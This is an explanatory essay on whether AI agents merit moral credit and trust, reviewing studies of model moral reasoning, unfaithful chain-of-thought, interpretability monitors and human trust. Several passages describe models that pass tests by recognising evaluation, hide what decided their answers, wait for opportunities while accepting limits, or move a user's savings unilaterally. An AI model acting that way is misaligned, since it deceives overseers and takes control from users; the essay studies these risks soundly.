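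Earlier models often had incoherent moral views. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered questions about abstract values fairly consistently. However, those answers explained at most 10% of the variation in the models' judgements about concrete cases, while people's answers explained 17% to 38% of the variation in theirs.

Lazar and two colleagues tested whether newer models have coherent preferences. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most worth choosing, and had the models repeatedly choose between these versions and other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model with no training in how to behave as an assistant scored 10%. The models seemed less coherent on subjects far from those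 covered by their training in good conduct. If that pattern holds, they are least coherent in the kind of case where the woman most needs evidence. Lazar stresses, however, that these forced choices are not meant to predict what models will do in practice.

### Do a model's stated reasons explain its answers?

A model's explanation of its decision could help the woman predict what it will do next, but only if the explanation is accurate. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a standard such as the opinions of experts or the public. Only 33 asked for justifications, and 27 judged their quality. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None investigated whether a model's justification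 had led to its verdict.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that most hard moral questions have no single right answer to grade a model against, because reasonable people disagree. They would instead look for acceptable verdicts, adequate justifications, consistency across similar cases and reasonable mistakes. Requiring mistakes to be reasonable is useful because people can take precautions against mistakes they can foresee. If the woman knows that her agent confuses suppliers with similar names, she can check those payments herself.

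*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between what models say and what they choose. The researchers gave six dilemmas to 13 models and collected more than 600 responses. One was the well-known Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife's life. Other AI models then classified the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles.

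The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20% of typical human responses. The average stage barely changed between dilemmas, or when the researchers asked a model to reason step by step or answer as a moral philosopher. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" because they think training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way.

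The stages alone are weak evidence for this. A philosopher might appeal to principles in all six dilemmas and still pay close attention to the differences between them. Kasat and colleagues also admit that the highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say, and that the classifying models had similar training.

Kasat and colleagues' other finding is more relevant to trust. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages, although most models' justifications and choices broadly matched. If a model's choices don't follow from its justifications, a user can't predict the choices by reading the justifications. But Kohlberg used the stages to classify people's reasons, and thought people at the same stage could disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. So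 it is unclear how a choice can belong to a lower stage than its justification.

Experiments that change one factor and check whether the model's explanation mentions it provide better evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. These models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a model can give lengthy reasoning and still omit something that decided its answer.

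A model's explanation of a decision can also differ from the reasoning it gave beforehand. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* reports how models responded to more than 600 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others. The models tended to reason about duties before answering, but appealed more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. Both explanations may be true, since a person can have both kinds of reason. But a user who saw only the later one would have a poor idea of how the model had reached its decision.

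The woman can check an explanation without looking inside her agent. If it says that it reported the refund because the money belongs to the supplier, she can ask what it would do if the supplier gave up its claim, or wait for a real case. A response that the explanation correctly predicted would support it. But if the agent recognised the question as a test, its answer might differ from what it would do.

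Tools that read a model's internal activity could help show whether an AI system warrants trust, because a model may find it harder to disguise that activity than to write a misleading explanation. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which develops such tools, has found it difficult to give a complete account of how a model works but has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

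An imperfect tool can still add to other evidence. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dishonest agents and an internal monitor misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 3% of dishonest agents would escape both. But the failures may not be independent, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could cause both checks to fail.

### Good, but impossible to verify

An AI system could be thoroughly good and still not warrant the trust of someone who had no way of knowing it. Suppose 100 agents pass every available test, 90 because they weigh people's claims and 10 because they recognise when they are being tested. If a woman owns one of the 90, her trust in it is well-grounded in the sense that the agent is trustworthy. But she can't tell it apart from the other 10, so her evidence supports only 90% confidence in it. That might be enough to let it pay small bills,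 but not to give it control of her life savings.

An AI agent can't show its user that it is good by telling her so, since a bad agent would tell her the same. But it can take her position into account. Suppose it correctly concludes that her son is stealing from her, and it could move her savings to an account he can't reach. This would protect her, but she would have good reason to fear an agent that moved her savings without asking whenever it was sure. Until she had all the facts, the transfer would look just like theft. A good agent that understood this would tell her what it had found and leave the money where it was.

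Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, which says the company wants Claude to be an AI people can rightly trust given the evidence they have. Even if Claude knows things its overseers don't, and is right that defying them would do good, Anthropic wants it not to deceive them or undermine their ability to correct it, because people can't yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough. Claude can still object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. Anthropic accepts that this policy will lead to worse outcomes in cases where defiance would have been right.

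The policy rules out some conduct that people admire. In the novel, Huckleberry Finn lies to men hunting for runaways in order to protect Jim. A similar policy would have allowed him to refuse to turn Jim in, but not to lie. Most readers are glad he lied, but they know that Jim is a person and that Huck has understood this, whereas an AI's overseers may have no way to tell a justified lie from a disastrous one.

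Because the woman can't check her agent's judgement, the agent has a moral reason not to gamble with her savings. If it follows the policy for that reason, it is responding to her situation and not merely obeying. This resembles Jones's idea of rich trustworthiness, which includes reliably signalling what others can count on you for.

However, the constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and training may not have produced a model like that. A badly motivated agent could also accept limits while it waited for a better opportunity. Its overseers would learn little about its motives from its restraint, but the restraint would reduce the harm it could do in the meantime and give them more time to discover the problem.

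### Evidence about developers and overseers

The woman can't inspect her agent's values, but she may find it easier to learn about the company that made it. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (FAccT 2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues argue that people who use an assistant are also trusting its developer. Users may trust either one to be competent and to be aligned with their interests. Manzini and colleagues look for evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's organisational practices, and third-party oversight.

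Evidence can support trust in an AI system's competence but not in its alignment, or the reverse. A company might build an agent that never misreads a bill, but collect a fee from suppliers whenever a customer pays without complaint. The company would then have a reason to make the agent slow to question bills, and a customer could suspect this from the company's accounts without knowing how the agent works. A charity with no such conflict of interest might build an agent that loses track of a customer's payments.

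Developers also make moral decisions that users never see. *Governing AI through character* argues that Anthropic builds many of its judgements into Claude through the principles, prompts and thresholds it chooses. For example, the company treats some disagreement as acceptable refusal and some as misalignment. Someone deciding whether to trust Claude therefore has reason to ask who made these choices and whether anyone outside the company can challenge them.

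A developer's disclosures about its failures are often better evidence than its claims of success. Anthropic's assessment of how its models broke into other organisations' systems was embarrassing to the company, which is some evidence of candour. But readers can't tell from a company's disclosures what it has left out, so they also need evidence from people it doesn't control.

Much of the research on moral competence has some connection to AI companies. Google DeepMind researchers helped write the roadmap, and an OpenAI grant helped fund both *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*. Neither paper's conclusions were flattering to the industry, so there is little sign that the money influenced them. It is a bigger problem if testers depend on a company for access to its systems, because the company can limit what they see or stop inviting them back.

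On the institutional account of trustworthy AI, publishing evidence is part of what makes a system trustworthy. That evidence would be useful to the woman only if outside testers examined the version she uses, under conditions that resemble ordinary work, and repeated the tests whenever the developer changed it. Her son checks a sample of the agent's accounts every month, so he might not notice for weeks that an update had made it careless with other people's money. A tester who examined every update before its release might find the fault before it caused any mistakes.

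## Do people keep moral credit and trust apart when they judge AI?

The woman will probably form an opinion of her agent long before any tester reports on it. If its messages sound honest and considerate, she may conclude that it is a good agent and that her money is safe with it. These are separate conclusions, but people usually reach both at once when they judge one another, often with good reason.

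### Why people look at motives

To trust someone, people have to guess how that person will behave in future situations. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Molly Crockett tells Daniel Kahneman that she can't get inside other people's heads, so she infers how trustworthy they will be from their judgements and decisions.

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested this idea with the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers is to push a stranger in front of it. In one of its studies, 219 Americans read the answers of two other people. One would push the stranger because five lives are worth more than one, and the other refused because killing is wrong. Participants rated the refuser as more moral (by 1.10 standard deviations) and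 more trustworthy (by 1.05). In a hypothetical Trust Game, they passed 63% of their money to the refuser, compared with 40% to the one who would push. They also expected the refuser to return more (43% compared with 24%).

About a quarter of the participants would have pushed the stranger themselves. They rated the two people as equally moral but expected the refuser to return more money. This result was barely significant and comes from only about 60 people, but people may be able to separate how much they admire someone from how they expect that person to act.

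Kahneman asked Crockett whether people like those who follow moral rules or those who are trustworthy, which are different things. Everett and colleagues suggest two reasons for trusting someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save many. Someone who thinks stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from you than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences, and refusing to kill also suggests an aversion to harming people. Later work gives the first reason some support. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian*, report that when Turpin and colleagues made people who would make the sacrifice seem more predictable, others no longer saw them differently from refusers. But predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the 2016 experiments also found that people trusted someone who respected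 the victim's wishes, even if that meant breaking a rule, more than someone who always kept to the rules. The preference for refusers also isn't universal. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, a replication catalogue entry, records one successful replication, but *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) disputes how general the effect is.

People also look at how someone decides. In experiments by Jordan and colleagues (2016), participants could help another person with or without first checking what it would cost them. Those who helped without checking were more trustworthy, and observers trusted them more. Participants seemed to know this, because they checked less often when others could see them. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, also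 found that people who helped without checking were more trustworthy, but found mixed evidence that observers trusted them more. The pattern did not extend to people who punished cheats. People may punish out of spite as well as fairness, so punishing reveals less about their motives.

Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, tested more directly whether people infer trustworthiness from motive. Participants chose whether to divide money generously or meanly with someone else before playing a Trust Game. Only some knew in advance that their choice might affect whether others trusted them later. Generous participants won more trust when their generosity could not have been strategic and the other player had reliable information about it. Some participants could also lie about their choice. Those who had been mean did so, and then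 proved untrustworthy in the game.

### What people attribute to AI

Malle's *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?* summarises a series of experiments, including a 2025 paper with colleagues on how people judge humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma. About 70% of people treat robots and AI as suitable targets of blame. They blame a robot more than a human for failing to act, but less for departing from what an authority wants. About 20% decline to rate a robot's moral trustworthiness, and more decline when the robot is simple. These figures come from separate lines of work, so they don't show whether the people who won't blame a robot are also the ones who won't rate its moral trustworthiness.

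Most people think of trust as having several parts. When Malle and a colleague asked participants to sort 41 words connected with trust into as many groups as they liked, 74% made at least four. The groups suggested five dimensions of trustworthiness. Competence and reliability make up what Malle calls performance trust, while being ethical, transparent and benevolent make up moral trust. People's trust in humans, robots and AI responds to evidence about each dimension separately.

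*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) also found reliability and good intentions linked in a survey of 157 people from 25 African countries who study AI or work with it. Asked what trust means to them, many combined terms common in AI policy, such as reliability and consistency, with honesty, integrity or goodwill. One wrote that trust means that "someone or something is reliable, honest, and has good intentions". The question was about trust in general, but 48 of the answers explicitly covered both people and things, while 29 mentioned only people. Amugongo and colleagues connect the respondents' views of trust with African philosophies in which a person can trust someone without being certain of their abilities, as long as she believes they will try to act in her interests. A user who trusted an AI agent in this way would need it to have intentions,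 and she could not learn from its test scores whether it had any.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) comes closest to testing credit and trust directly. It reports nine studies with nearly 4,000 British participants. In one, 362 people read about either an AI or a man called Tom whose intelligence suddenly increased. The researchers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Participants still thought the change would make whichever one they read about care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. This expected concern rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

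In another of these studies, 365 people said what they expected the increase in intelligence to change. Expecting better motives predicted greater trust. Once the analysis accounted for expected motives, expecting a better grasp of moral norms predicted slightly less trust. People therefore seem to trust an AI more when they think it means well, and to think it means well partly because it is intelligent. However, they also expected the more intelligent AI to be more dangerous.

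Myers and Everett note that more capable models currently tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who trusts a capable model because she assumes that intelligent things are kind may be right about that model, but only by luck, and she will be wrong about an equally capable model that nobody trained to be safe.

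Their 2025 paper measured trust and blame in the same participants. In its first two studies, about 2,000 people read moral advice from either a human or an AI. They trusted the AI less, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice than for following the same advice from a human. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it aimed at the greatest total good by recommending killing one person to save several. This held even after adjusting for whether participants agreed with the advice. These effects were fairly modest. In the second study, whether the adviser was human accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust that other factors left unexplained, and whether the advice was utilitarian accounted for about 12%.

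Participants were also more inclined to regard good advice as a fluke when it came from an AI. When they agreed with a human adviser, they expected to agree with that person again. So people don't draw all the same conclusions from a machine's good advice as from a person's, though they seem more willing to do so when they are told that the machine is highly intelligent.

Two further studies, with 189 and 377 people, suggest that responding to reasons may make people trust an adviser somewhat less. One adviser always refused to sacrifice anyone. Another refused to kill one person to save five but agreed when the number rose to 1,000, and ignored an irrelevant change in the decision-maker's sex. In the larger study, participants agreed with these two advisers about equally often but had more trust in the one that always refused. They had the least trust in an adviser that changed its answer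 only because of the irrelevant detail. Myers and Everett didn't mention that any of the advisers might be artificial until participants had rated how trustworthy they were, so the result concerns advisers in general. It also involves killing, where many people want a firm rule, and they might feel differently about an agent that drops a claim when the supplier waives it.

There seem to be no experiments that ask the same people how much praise an AI deserves and how far they would trust it. Studies of blame are a poor substitute, because the conditions for blame may differ from those for praise, and participants in the 2025 paper were blaming the person who took the advice. In a better experiment, participants would read about the claim-weighing, rule-following and reward-trained agents, all of which report the refund, and learn how each behaves in unfamiliar cases. They would then rate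 how much credit each agent deserves and bet real money on what it does next. If they bet more on an agent they gave more credit than on one they knew to be equally reliable, credit would be influencing their trust.

### Following advice without trusting the adviser

People's stated trust in a system may not predict whether they rely on it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after learning it could sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish. Yet the advice shifted their judgements by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant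 difference based on who they thought had written it.

In the second study, 490 people first tried a system called AdviceAI. For half of them, the researchers had secretly instructed it to give useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The participants who got useless advice trusted the system much less than the others did. But when it later gave sensible-looking advice about one of the dilemmas, they moved towards its recommendation at least as far as those who had seen it perform well.

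A third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons that AdviceAI gave for the selfish option. A recommendation with no reasons, only a summary of the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards that option, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

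Nothing was at stake in these dilemmas. In the second study, selfish advice also influenced people more than unselfish advice did, perhaps because it gave them permission to do what they already wanted. But the gap between trust and influence also appears outside Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice.

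### Does a caring manner mean the same thing in a machine?

A signal of good character is informative only if people with bad character send it less often. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a mathematical model of such signals in which people win trust by making sacrifices that untrustworthy people are less willing to make, even if the sacrifices benefit nobody.

Some invented figures show what happens when the cost disappears. Suppose half of all bookkeepers are honest, and that 60% of the honest ones and 15% of the dishonest ones show unprompted concern for suppliers. If a bookkeeper shows such concern, the chance that he is honest rises from 50% to 80%:

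0.5 × 0.60 ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.80

Suppose half of all AI agents are honest, but developers have trained every agent to sound considerate, so that 95% of honest and dishonest agents alike express concern for suppliers. The same calculation then gives a 50% chance that the woman's agent is honest, so she learns nothing about its honesty from its kind words. Those words are like the generosity of the players in Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment who knew that being generous might benefit them.

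The inference can also fail because a machine's good qualities may not go together as a person's usually do. A bookkeeper who is gentle with an upset client probably cares about other people's interests too. Language models can be less consistent. The model that researchers trained on poisonous fish recipes answered harmlessly when the user was a bored driver but sometimes misbehaved when the user was on a fishing trip.

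Still, training that makes a model sound caring may also improve its conduct. Claude misbehaved less often after training on thoughtful ethical advice, so a developer's use of such training is some evidence of how its model will behave. But that evidence comes from tests of conduct, and the woman can't get it from the tone of her agent's messages.

She would learn more from good conduct that training was unlikely to have rewarded. If her agent reports a mistake just after being told to maximise her balance, with no sign that anyone is checking, its honesty is harder to explain as an attempt to score well, and is the closest machine equivalent to generosity that could not have been strategic.

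### Two errors

One error is to trust a system because it seems good. Participants in the AdviceAI experiments rated AdviceAI more trustworthy when it recommended the unselfish option, although the recommendation was little evidence of its competence. The woman would make the same error if she gave her agent control of her savings because it had written kindly about the supplier. Even if the agent deserved credit for its concern, it might believe a fraudster's letter.

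The opposite error is to refuse to rely on a dependable system because it deserves no credit. Myers and Everett cite research in which people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. They also cite evidence that people distrust AI with moral decisions because they think it has no inner experience. A lack of inner experience may be a good reason to deny AI credit, but an agent doesn't need inner experience to compare a payment with a bill. If the woman's finances are simple, she could lose money by rejecting the rule-following agent for a warmer one that makes more mistakes.

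Refusing to rely on a system that lacks moral concern is a mistake only when moral concern would make no difference to what the person relies on it to do. It does make a difference with the reward-trained agent, and with an AI companion whose user wants it to care about her.

The same person can make both errors, telling a researcher that no machine deserves her trust and then accepting her agent's next recommendation because nothing in it looks wrong. Showing people a system's record may correct the first error but not the second. Malle reports that when people taught robots, their trust closely followed how well the robots were doing and how hard the task was. The people who had read about interpretive dance also adjusted their trust, but they still took AdviceAI's next piece of advice. The woman therefore has a reason to keep her bank's £200 approval limit even if she already considers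 herself suspicious of her agent.
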